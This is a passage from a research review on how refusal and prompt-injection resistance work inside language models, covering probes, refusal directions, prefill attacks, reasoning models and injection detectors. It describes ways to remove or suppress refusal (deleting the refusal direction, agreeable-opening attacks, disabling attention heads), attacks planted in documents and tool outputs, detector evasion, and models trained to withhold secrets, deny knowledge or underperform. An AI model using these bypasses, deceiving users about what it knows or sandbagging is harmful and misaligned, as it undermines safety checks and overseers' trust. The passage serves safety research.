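For Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's answers was around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. The smaller models did worse, although many of their correlations were still around 0.6. These figures are for the best layer, so they are probably a little too high. The probes did best on countries and worse on political leaders and invented people. The weaker results for invented people are reassuring, since the models can't have learned anything about them. The probe predicts what the model would say, which may be only a prejudice. The researchers had no true values for most of these attributes, and some, such as the attractiveness of a country, don't have one.

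The researchers then trained probes on the base models, which don't refuse, and applied them to the chat versions. For many attributes, especially of countries, these probes predicted the chat models' answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves. The associations must therefore have formed before the models learned to refuse, and later training left them largely unchanged.

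To find out whether the models use this information, Shrivastava and Holtzman had them compare up to 15,000 pairs per attribute, for example by saying which of two occupations has the higher average IQ. They turned the choices into a score $s$ for each occupation with the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ ranks above } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

In Gemma-2-9B, the scores for IQ and for the percentage of women correlated with the probe's predictions at more than 0.7. The researchers take this as a sign that the information influences the model's judgements. But the models typically refused the comparisons too, so the researchers had to bypass refusal again. The result shows that two kinds of answer agree when refusal is bypassed. The researchers raise the possibility that the associations also affect ordinary answers, such as career advice, but this result doesn't show that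 they do.

Not all of this information was refused to begin with. The share of questions about occupations that each model refused varied enormously:

| Attribute | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | Yi-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Percentage of women | 10% | 100% | 7% |
| Average IQ | 80% | 84% | 22% |
| Divorce rate | 100% | 100% | 28% |

Gemma-2-9B readily gave the percentage of women in most occupations, so one of the two clearest results in the comparison test mostly concerns information the model doesn't withhold.

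The larger gap in the evidence is that the neutral sentence contains no request. The study shows that stored associations survive training, and they probably also come up when a model reads a country's name in a question it goes on to refuse. It doesn't show that a refused question makes the model compute the answer. The probe may also be deriving the figure itself. If the hidden state for a country reflects its wealth, and the model tends to give richer countries higher IQ figures, a probe could predict the figure before the model had produced one.

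One of the study's checks suggests that the question does add something. When the probes read hidden states from the prompts that bypassed refusal, one of the two methods raised nearly all the correlations by more than 0.1. Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that the models may be partly making up their answers to those prompts. The attributes are also all numbers, so the results don't cover requests for instructions or plans.

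### Models that withhold an answer they could give

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether a refusing model has the answer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with two options, A and B. In one version of each prompt they asked for the letter, and in the other they told the model to withhold it for safety reasons. The model always obeyed, but a linear probe recovered the withheld letter every time from the hidden state at the token where the model was about to refuse.

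So here the answer was present during the refusal itself, but it no longer showed in the output scores, where the correct letter beat the wrong one only half the time, as expected by chance. The block had therefore removed the preference for the correct letter from those scores as well as putting a refusal first. This fits late suppression well, but one of the paper's analyses uses only 114 question texts for 256 pairs of prompts. If the probe's data repeated questions in the same way, the probe could have memorized the answers to some of them.

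Liu and colleagues also copied the hidden state at the last token from the answering run into the refusing run. In the upper layers, this restored the correct letter. They describe this as releasing the withheld answer, but the copied state came from a run in which the model was about to answer, so it may already have contained the answer. In two larger Qwen models, the same patch restored the letter in the output scores, though only at deeper layers, and it no longer changed what the models wrote.

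The answer in these experiments is a single letter, and the prompt lists both options. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, uses a similar format, modelled on a forensic test in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among decoys. From questions that a model answers correctly, Dingeto computes the average difference between the hidden state at the correct option, $x_{q,c}$, and the mean of the states at the wrong ones:

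$$w = \underset{q}{\mathrm{average}}\,\big(x_{q,c} - \bar{x}_{q,\text{wrong}}\big)$$

On a new question, the option whose state points furthest along $w$ counts as the one the model recognises. Across eight models told to give wrong answers, this method picked out the correct option 70 to 87 percent of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it did so 28 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. It also worked on models trained to underperform. When Dingeto added $w$ to a wrong option in Gemma-2-9B, the model chose that option 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions, so the model makes some use of this information.

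A model can refuse as soon as it recognises the topic, so it does not need to work out the answer first. Identifying the right option helps when a model has to answer wrongly, because the model can then avoid it, just as Claude needed a representation of "France" to avoid naming it.

Some of the models that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained to keep secrets seem to have already worked out the answer when they refused to give it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes versions of Gemma 2 9B that hinted at a secret word but never said it, and others that acted on knowledge of the user's gender while denying that they had it. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed coded instructions without revealing them. The researchers used the logit lens and sparse autoencoders (networks that split a hidden state into separate features) to read the models' hidden states, then gave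 the readings to a smaller model that had to guess the secret.

The readings helped the guesser in most settings when the model was doing a task that drew on its secret. They helped less when the model was asked for the secret directly, and hardly at all with the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without accessing the secret, so the secret showed up in only a fraction of runs. This is the best evidence so far that refusing doesn't require retrieving the answer first. But it depends on the tools having found nothing, and the logit lens is known to miss content that the J-lens picks up.

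An earlier draft of the study found the readings much more effective for the secret word. The training data was so narrow that the models' hidden states leaned towards the secret whatever the prompt. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, most of that advantage disappeared. For the same reason, other studies of models trained to withhold a single fact could overstate how much of a refused answer is present.

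Content may also fade towards the output for reasons other than a safeguard. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether models can detect that researchers have inserted a concept into their hidden states. Signs of detection appeared in the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last ones. The paper suggests that post-training, the original training text or the unfamiliarity of the question could explain the drop, but doesn't test any of these.

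These results are compatible if what a model computes depends on what it needs in order to withhold the answer. When the prompt lists the options or tells the model to avoid the right one, the answer is usually decodable. When the topic alone is enough reason to refuse, the model may never retrieve the answer. None of these studies looked at whether a model that refuses has computed the intermediate steps of a longer answer.

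### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment could use harmless questions, such as the one about Victorinox. Researchers would train one copy of a model to refuse questions about knives and leave another copy willing to answer them. They would then probe for "Switzerland" and "Bern" in three situations: when the first copy refuses the question, when it reads a neutral sentence that mentions Victorinox, and when the second copy answers. If $A$ is the probe's accuracy beyond what the text of the prompt alone would allow, then

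$$R = \frac{A_{\text{refused}} - A_{\text{mentioned}}}{A_{\text{answered}} - A_{\text{mentioned}}}$$

would be near 0 if the refused question adds nothing to the mere mention of the name, and near 1 if the model gets as far as it does when it answers. A high value for "Switzerland" and a low one for "Bern" would mean that the model had started on the answer and stopped. Each question would have to appear in either the probe's training data or the test, never both. The refusal training would also need plenty of unrelated text, to avoid the problem in the earlier draft of the secrets study.

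To test whether the model uses the intermediate step, researchers could replace "Switzerland" with "Japan" in the middle layers of the refusing run and remove the refusal only in the last few layers. If the model then said "Tokyo", it must have started using the country to find the capital before the refusal was removed, because few layers would remain after that to work out a capital from scratch.

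The features that Dong and colleagues studied would be a good starting point for long answers. A probe trained on the willing copy could estimate the length of a response from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. When applied to the refusing copy, the probe might predict the length of a two-line apology or that of the page-long sharpening plan the other copy writes. The longer prediction would suggest that the refusing copy had outlined an answer, provided that the length couldn't be predicted from the question's wording alone.

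## Where in the model is refusal decided?

A model has to compute that it should refuse a request even if it never starts working out an answer. Researchers can study this computation more directly than they can study an answer the model doesn't write, because refusals appear in the output. They can sort requests by whether the model refused them and compare the model's hidden states just before it replied.

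### The refusal direction

The usual method is a subtraction. Researchers record the hidden state at one layer and one token for many requests that the model refuses and many that it answers. They average each group and take the difference, which gives the refusal direction:

$$r = \underset{\text{refused}}{\mathrm{average}}\; h_\ell \;-\; \underset{\text{answered}}{\mathrm{average}}\; h_\ell$$

Suppose a model's hidden states each have only two numbers, and the model refuses questions about knives but answers questions about spoons. Two knife questions give the states (5, 1) and (3, 3), which average (4, 2). Two spoon questions give (2, 1) and (0, 3), which average (1, 2). The refusal direction is the difference between the averages, (3, 0). Adding it to the spoon state (2, 1) gives (5, 1), the state of a refused question. Deleting it sets the first number to zero in every state, so that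 number no longer distinguishes the two groups. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models and showed that deleting it stopped the models from refusing.

The subtraction picks up anything that differs between the groups. If the knife questions were also longer, and the second number tracked length, the refused questions might average (4, 6) instead, and the direction would become (3, 4). A long question about spoons, at (1, 6), would then score higher along that direction than a short question about knives, at (4, 2).

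This happened in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which computed a similar direction from the last token of harmful and harmless instructions. In 71 of 75 training runs, an instruction's last token explained its score on that direction. After the researchers corrected for the endings, models with the same training still agreed fairly well on the scores (a correlation of 0.74), so the direction also reflected something besides the endings.

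### Harmfulness and refusal

Most requests that a model refuses are harmful, so a refusal direction might simply be a harmfulness direction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this with harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. The two positions differ because chat formats put a few marker tokens between the user's text and the reply.

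At the end of the instruction, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused, so the same request lay closer to others it answered. The researchers had noticed that models refuse far less often when the marker tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

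Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction switched the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

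The second of these results is weaker. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting refusal words that depend on the context. If so, it might also favour "No", and the unchanged answer wouldn't show that the model's judgement was unchanged.

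Later evidence partly supports the harmfulness result. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports that adding a harm direction reversed 33 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23 percent in an initial test but none in a stricter test that matched the size of the change to a random control.

If the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, a jailbreak could work even if the model still detects the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal in place. *HARC* (2026) also treats the signals as separable but reports that attacks suppress both before the reply begins, so which signals are suppressed probably depends on the attack.

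### What post-training adds

Reblitz-Richardson traced moral content and refusal through the released training stages of OLMo-3-7B. For each of three collections of short texts, Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction for moral content by subtracting the model's average state over neutral texts from its average over morally loaded ones. The refusal direction came from the token just before the marker that opens the model's turn. Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

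By the end of pretraining, which produces the base model, the representation of moral content had a similarity of 0.999 to its fully trained form. The chat model's refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to the direction obtained by the same subtraction in the base model. Chance would rarely produce a similarity above 0.07, so the base model contained a weak precursor of the refusal direction, but this precursor did not become more similar to the later direction as pretraining went on.

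Comparing 0.999 with 0.155 overstates the difference, because only the second figure covers post-training. The refusal precursor also settled almost completely during pretraining, and the moral directions rotated by about 40 degrees during post-training, to a similarity of 0.757. Comparing 0.757 with 0.155 is fairer, and it still supports the conclusion that post-training mostly keeps the model's moral content and builds most of the refusal signal.

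The refusal signal is also found at the token just before the reply, where hidden states varied in only about 9 to 15 independent ways in all four models that Reblitz-Richardson examined. Over the words of ordinary texts, they varied in more than 33 ways in the three models for which the study gives a figure. Much of what the model represents about a request therefore cannot easily be read at that token, and attention has to bring in whatever the refusal depends on.

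To find out what it depends on, Reblitz-Richardson ran a causal test on OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. An example of such a pair is a request for help with embezzling an employer's funds and one for help with managing them honestly. The test copied part of the hidden state from one request to the other and measured the change in two signals at the token before the reply, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. For a signal $s$ and the $k$ leading directions of moral content, the share of the effect is

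$$R_s(k) = \frac{\text{change in } s \text{ from copying only those } k \text{ directions}}{\text{change in } s \text{ from copying everything}}$$

| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying moral content along more than three directions continued to change the judgement signal but had no further effect on refusal. A single harm direction gave a share of 0.33 for refusal, at least as much as all 16 moral directions together. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm, and about three-quarters of what drives it lies outside the measured moral content. Deleting the refusal direction reduced the model's refusal rate from 25 percent to zero, but its accuracy on moral judgements fell only from 75 to 73 percent.

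The gap between the table's two columns is less certain than it looks. With 42 pairs, the interval for the study's overall measure of the difference (0.21) ran from −0.07 to 0.39. The test also measured internal signals rather than actual refusals. OLMo-3 may be a poor model for studying refusal, because it refused only about 17 percent of the most serious requests on a graded scale.

Other model families gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral content accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, compared with 0.59 for the harm direction alone. Deleting Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75 to 60 percent. Qwen2.5-7B's results fell in between, but there were too few pairs for a firm conclusion. For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence that refusal follows harm is only correlational. Reblitz-Richardson therefore claims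 the causal result only for OLMo-3.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that base models refuse some harmful questions, contrary to the common claim that they don't. Without any post-training, Llama-3-8B refused 48 percent, Qwen-2.5-7B 35 percent and Mistral-7B 16 percent. The researchers then searched each model for a small set of feed-forward neurons that controls refusal, and found sets with less than 1 percent of the parameters. With only those neurons active in the feed-forward steps, the models refused every harmful question, and with only those neurons removed, they refused none.

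The perfect score is weaker evidence than the removal results, because the search rewarded refusals and neurons that made the model refuse everything would also score 100 percent. On another set of harmful requests, removing the neurons raised compliance from between 33 and 48 percent to about 90 percent, far more than removing the same number of random neurons did. But there is no single refusal circuit. Separate searches of the same model produced sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26 percent, and each set was sufficient for refusal.

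These findings are compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's. Yu and colleagues show that a base model can refuse, while the similarity of 0.155 shows that the base model's signal at one particular token differs from the one the chat model later uses. The set of neurons also changed during safety training. As the researchers trained Llama to refuse, the overlap between the sets at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98 percent at the start to 78 percent after 20 checkpoints. Post-training seems to build on an existing ability to refuse and change how the model triggers it.

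### From recognising harm to refusing

Within a single forward pass, a probe can usually detect harm at lower layers than those where an intervention changes the refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that attention in the early layers made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate, while feed-forward steps in the late layers contributed most to the refusal signal. The two processes appear to be linked, because altering attention in lower layers changed the final refusal signal, and restoring the normal feed-forward steps in the layers above removed much of that change.

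In the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni, *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) could separate harmful from benign requests almost perfectly at every layer it tested, but deleting the relevant direction at layer 8 had only about a seventieth of the effect on refusal that deleting it at layer 16 had. In Gemma-2-9B, a text model with 42 layers, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that deleting a component linked to refusing harmful requests had almost no effect at layer 9 but a clear one at layer 20. Deleting it at layer 31 also changed the wording of the remaining objections, which tended to warn that the request was dangerous instead of saying "I cannot". A component for another category of refusal already had an effect at layer 9, so different refusals may form at different depths even within one model.

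Other methods also point to the middle layers. *EmoRSS* (2026) used probes to predict refusal from the end of the user's message and from the last token before the reply. In the lower layers, the two positions worked about equally well. From layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, the last token before the reply worked better at every layer, which fits with the refusal taking shape there. Reblitz-Richardson found that copying in the state from a harmless request reliably lowered the refusal signal in Llama's lower layers but no longer did so by layer 16, so refusal was largely decided by halfway through the model.

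*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared intact models with copies that had lost their refusals through further training. Copying the intact model's hidden state into the damaged copy restored refusal suddenly from a certain layer on, rather than gradually across layers.

Few refusals seem to depend on any single upper layer. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless requests with a score of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Skipping a single later layer turned six refusals into harmful compliance but left 170 others unchanged.

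Tests that change one layer at a time also tend to make refusal seem to be decided later than it is, because later layers can compensate for a change, and a change near the output has few layers after it. In the audio model, deleting the direction at layer 8 alone hardly affected refusal, but deleting the directions in layers 8 to 15 together did affect it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar effect in a multilingual model. Adding a harm direction at layer 10 made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the increase faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) concludes that late layers govern refusal in models that take images and text, because suppressing the refusal signal had the most effect there. Part of that pattern would be expected wherever the refusal originated, since fewer layers remain to compensate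 for a late change.

### The first words of the reply

A refusal's position in the text is separate from its position in the layers. The first word "Sorry" could result from a signal that formed at layer 5 or at layer 30. Researchers who call safety training "shallow" often mean that it affects only the first few tokens of a response, whichever layers are involved.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this by comparing chat models with their base versions. They took harmful requests $x$ with ready-made harmful answers $y$, and at each position $k$ compared the two models' probabilities for the next token:

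$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the models make identical predictions. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues likewise found in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that safety training changes later positions very little.

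Starting a reply with a refusal also makes a base model less likely to give a harmful answer. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69 percent of requests, but starting its reply with one of five short refusals reduced the rate to between 2 and 16 percent. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85 percent to between 1 and 14 percent. Base models can therefore continue a refusal once it has begun, and post-training may reduce harmful answers largely by making models start with one. Qi and colleagues attribute this to how models are trained. People rarely write training examples in which an assistant begins a harmful answer and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning that could be penalised.

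Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined models' internal states during an attack that exploits this pattern by supplying an agreeable opening for the model's reply. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack reduced the refusal rate from 100 to 3 percent. A probe at the end of the prompt gave the requests that the model answered under attack a harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for refused requests and 0.055 for harmless ones. The attack could not have changed these scores, because it adds text only after the prompt, but they show that the model complied even though it had registered the harm. The result held in three other small models, and larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, also had a strong harm signal while refusing much less often.

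The harm signal still made some difference. When Kwon weakened the attack so that the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29, the harm score predicted the outcome moderately well (0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance). The opening seems to outweigh the harm signal without stopping it from influencing the decision.

Kwon then tried to restore refusals by adding the harm direction to hidden states during the reply. Adding it over the first half restored refusal in 42 percent of cases, about the same as adding it throughout (41 percent). Adding it only over the second half restored 6 percent, even at double strength, and adding it only at the start restored 9 percent. Adding the full difference between the model's usual refusing state and its state under attack worked better, restoring 74 percent over the first half, while a random vector of the same size restored none. Refusal therefore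 fails over a stretch of early tokens rather than at the first one.

The attack might work by switching off a safety mechanism, or the model might just be continuing the text it has been given, as any language model does. To distinguish these, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the supplied opening. In the chat model, refusals rose from 3 to 24 percent, compared with 1 percent when Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other text. The base model reacted in much the same way, which weakens the evidence that a safety mechanism was recovering. Blocking attention to the opening cut the base model's harmful content from 64 to 25 percent, while blocking other attention left it at 64. A base model with 7 billion parameters gave similar results.

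This favours ordinary continuation as the main explanation. The supplied words keep both models complying, and safety training mainly affects what happens when they no longer do. The chat model then shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. Kwon describes the base model as having no refusal behaviour, which isn't quite right if base models refuse as often as Yu and colleagues found. But the base model's small shift towards refusal words suggests that its refusals did not drive the result. The test couldn't affect the first word after the opening, so it shows what keeps the model complying rather than what makes it start.

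### Refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write much more text in which a refusal could form or fail. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 requests to four open reasoning models. For each request, they generated five separate pieces of reasoning and then five replies from each. In all four models, replies that shared the same reasoning agreed more closely than replies to the same request with different reasoning, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome. With GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost fixed once the reasoning was complete.

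To find where the choice between refusing and complying became fixed, the researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence and let the model continue ten times from there. They used 32 requests per model, chosen because the reasoning strongly affected the result. In a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. Of two openings with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to refusal in every run and the other to compliance in almost every run. These openings had broadly similar effects in another model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was settled more gradually. Reblitz-Richardson inserted written arguments into this model's reasoning, which led it to refuse all seven benign requests tested and to comply with six of ten prohibited ones.

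A refusal can also weaken at the end of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to distinguish hidden states before refusals from those before ordinary answers, and applied it to each token. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Models with better safety records showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose.

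Yin and colleagues read the high score as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe may have been detecting harmful subject matter during the reasoning, since the refusals in its training data came from harmful requests and the ordinary answers came from everyday conversations. In that case, the models may have recognised the harm without ever being set to refuse. That would resemble the separation Zhao and colleagues found between the end of the instruction and the end of the prompt.

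The causal evidence supports active suppression more directly. Yin and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the refusal score at the closing markers. Disabling 3 percent of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 percent, from about 32 percent in two of the models on a standard set of harmful requests. Unlike Kwon, they had no base-model control, so the heads might simply carry the reasoning forward into an answer, as an agreeable opening carries a reply forward.

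In Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests, deleting a single refusal direction also worked less reliably on reasoning models than it had on ordinary chat models. The deletion typically lowered the reasoning models' scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30 percent. When the written reasoning helps determine whether a model refuses, no single token or direction fully accounts for the refusal.

### Is "late" the right word?

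In ordinary chat models, whether a request is harmful can often be decoded from the lower layers, and the refusal becomes hard to reverse around the middle layers. The upper layers turn the refusal into words and can sometimes still overturn it. Refusal is therefore only partly "late" in terms of layers, and it isn't the last-moment barrier that the late-suppression hypothesis describes.

Refusal may begin to form before the end of the prompt, while the model is still reading the request. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) patched refusal-related hidden states at different tokens of a prompt in two 3-billion-parameter models. When the patch covered only one or a few tokens, patching just after the harmful concept restored refusal more effectively than patching the end of the prompt, peaking at about 60 percent compared with 30 percent. When the patch covered six tokens, patching the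 end of the prompt worked about as well.

The decision to refuse continues after the reply starts. In the multilingual model, adding the harm direction once had no lasting effect, but adding it at every new token recovered about 65 percent of the lost refusals. A model that begins with "Sorry" still has to produce the rest of the refusal one token at a time, and the words it has already written help sustain the refusal. In a reasoning model, the outcome may depend on the first sentence of its reasoning or on the last few tokens before the reply, so no single position in the text accounts for refusal in general.

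## What happens inside a model that resists prompt injection?

To summarise a web page about kitchens, a model has to process all of its text, including a planted line about knives. Finding that line represented in the model's hidden states therefore doesn't show that the model failed to resist the injection. The injection succeeds only if the model follows the line in its reply, and researchers have begun to look for the layers where the line starts to affect what the model does.

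### Where researchers can reverse compliance

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers told each model to act as a customer-service assistant for an invented company and to discuss only its products. They then sent 300 messages. Some were ordinary questions. Others were attacks that either openly told the model to abandon its role or pursued the same aim inside a plausible story. The researchers sorted the replies to the attacks into those that complied and those that resisted.

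Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. A probe could tell attacks from harmless messages with at least 80 percent accuracy at every layer, starting with the first. To find out which layers affected the reply, the researchers averaged the hidden state at the last token of the prompt over the runs in which the model resisted:

$$\mu_\ell = \underset{\text{resistant runs}}{\mathrm{average}}\; h_\ell^{(\text{last})}$$

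They then took runs in which the model complied, replaced the state at that token with $\mu_\ell$, and let the model continue. They also tried replacing only what the attention step or the feed-forward step added at that layer. The table gives the share of complying runs in which each change made the model resist.

| Layer | Whole state replaced | Attention output only | Feed-forward output only |
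|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

The sharp rise began around layer 19. In the other models, too, patching had little effect in roughly the first 40 percent of the layers. It worked best somewhere between 63 and 91 percent of the way up, where it reversed 77 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the model.

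Some prompts led the model to resist on some runs and comply on others, which allowed a comparison without any difference in wording. On these prompts, Qwen3-4B resisted 57 percent of the time. Inserting the average resistant state at layer 24 raised this to 93 percent, while inserting the average complying state barely changed it, at 54 percent. A random change of the same size lowered it to 15 percent. The increase therefore comes from what the resistant state contains rather than from disruption.

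Despite the paper's title, the decision doesn't seem to happen at layer 24. Replacing what either step adds at that layer recovers less than a quarter of the effect, so most of the signal must already be in the layer's input. Wen and colleagues therefore describe layer 24 as a point of leverage on a decision that earlier layers have built up.

The low figures for the early layers have the same limitation as those from Rana's patches for forbidden words, because the layers above a patch can still attend to the attack's tokens. The sweep mainly shows that the information used for the decision reaches the last token somewhere between layers 16 and 24. To learn when the attack's tokens stop affecting the decision, researchers would have to patch those tokens rather than the last one.

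The relevant part of the hidden state is small. Qwen3-4B's hidden states have 2,560 numbers, but changing them along only eight directions reversed 81 percent of cases, close to the 90.5 percent for the full patch. In a related test, eight learned directions reversed 86 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for eight random ones. Eight directions also recovered about nine-tenths of the full effect in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

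### How far the result extends

In the main tests, the attack was in the user's own message, and the right response was to decline politely. The experiment is therefore closer to the refusal studies than to the web page about kitchens, where the right response is to finish the summary. The patch may work partly by making the model more inclined to decline. One control is consistent with this. On attacks hidden in a story, the average resistant state reversed 96.5 percent of cases at layer 30, while the average state from harmless questions, which the model answers, reversed 42.1 percent.

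Wen and colleagues also placed attacks inside retrieved documents. On 600 such prompts, the average resistant state reversed at most 43.3 percent of cases, at the top layer, and a random vector of the same size did equally well. The researchers suggest that the documents covered so many topics that the average mostly reflected the topics. On a smaller set, with 44 complying runs, they instead used the resistant state from the direct attacks. This reversed 95.5 percent of cases at layer 24, and the model wrote coherent refusals. The late layers can evidently stop the model from obeying a document, but these results don't show that they return it to the user's task.

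The effect was also smaller when the attacks were worded more variously. On attacks from two public collections, the patch reversed only 12.2 percent of cases at layer 24, again the best layer, compared with 1.1 percent for a random vector. On two other collections, whose attacks follow more of a template, the patch reversed 66 and 70 percent of cases at the same layer.

In other kinds of system, patching a single token hardly worked at all:

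- When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing before it replied, the best patch reversed 21 percent of cases. The decision may be spread over the reasoning, as it seems to be when reasoning models refuse.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, the best patch reversed 6 percent, against 4 percent for a random vector.
- When Mistral-7B acted as an agent and met attacks in the output of its tools, no patch did better than a random vector at any layer.

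The agent tests most clearly distinguish noticing an injection from obeying it. In each of three models, a probe could tell poisoned tool outputs from clean ones perfectly, starting at the first layer. A probe predicting whether the model would comply scored only 0.72 on one set of tasks and 0.54 on another (0.5 is chance).

### What the first layer picks up

Accurate detection at the first layer may only mean that attacks use distinctive words. When Wen and colleagues tested this by disguising the spelling, a detector trained on the first layer caught only 13.3 percent of attacks, while detectors on layers 24 and 36 caught them all. The first-layer signal therefore mostly reflects the attacks' wording.

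The researchers also compared the detectors on harmless questions that use the vocabulary of attacks. The layer 24 detector scored 0.993, well above those at layer 1 (0.888) and layer 36 (0.892). They take this as independent support for their account, because layer 24 was also the best layer for patching. But they trained the detectors to tell attacks from harmless messages, whether or not the model complied. Such a detector should work best at the layer where the model represents a message's meaning most clearly, which may not be the layer that determines whether it complies. An attacker who knew about the detector could also cut the share of attacks it caught to 48 percent while still getting the model to comply.

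Post-training appears to change how a model responds to attacks without changing its ability to recognize them. The base version of Qwen3-4B complied with 65 percent of the attacks, and the post-trained version with 28 percent. In both versions, a probe on the first layer could distinguish attacks from ordinary questions perfectly. In the upper layers, the difference between complying and resisting states was 74 percent larger after post-training. This resembles what Reblitz-Richardson found for moral content and refusal.

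### Noticing an attack and following it

If recognising an attack and obeying it are separate, a detector could be good at spotting attacks but poor at spotting when the model obeys them. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five internal signals for this difference. Both researchers work for a company that sells AI security, though they didn't invent any of the five signals. They gave versions of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 a task along with outside text, which contained a planted instruction in 2,000 prompts and none in another 1,000. Another model judged that the attack succeeded 800 times with Qwen and 569 times with Gemma.

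For each signal $s$, the score is the chance that a random attack ranks above a random harmless prompt:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(\text{attack}) > s(\text{harmless})\big)$$

| Signal | What it measures | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Loss of attention to the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
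| Exposure probe | Whether an agent has just met an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | Whether the outside text resembles a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | Words related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | Whether the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

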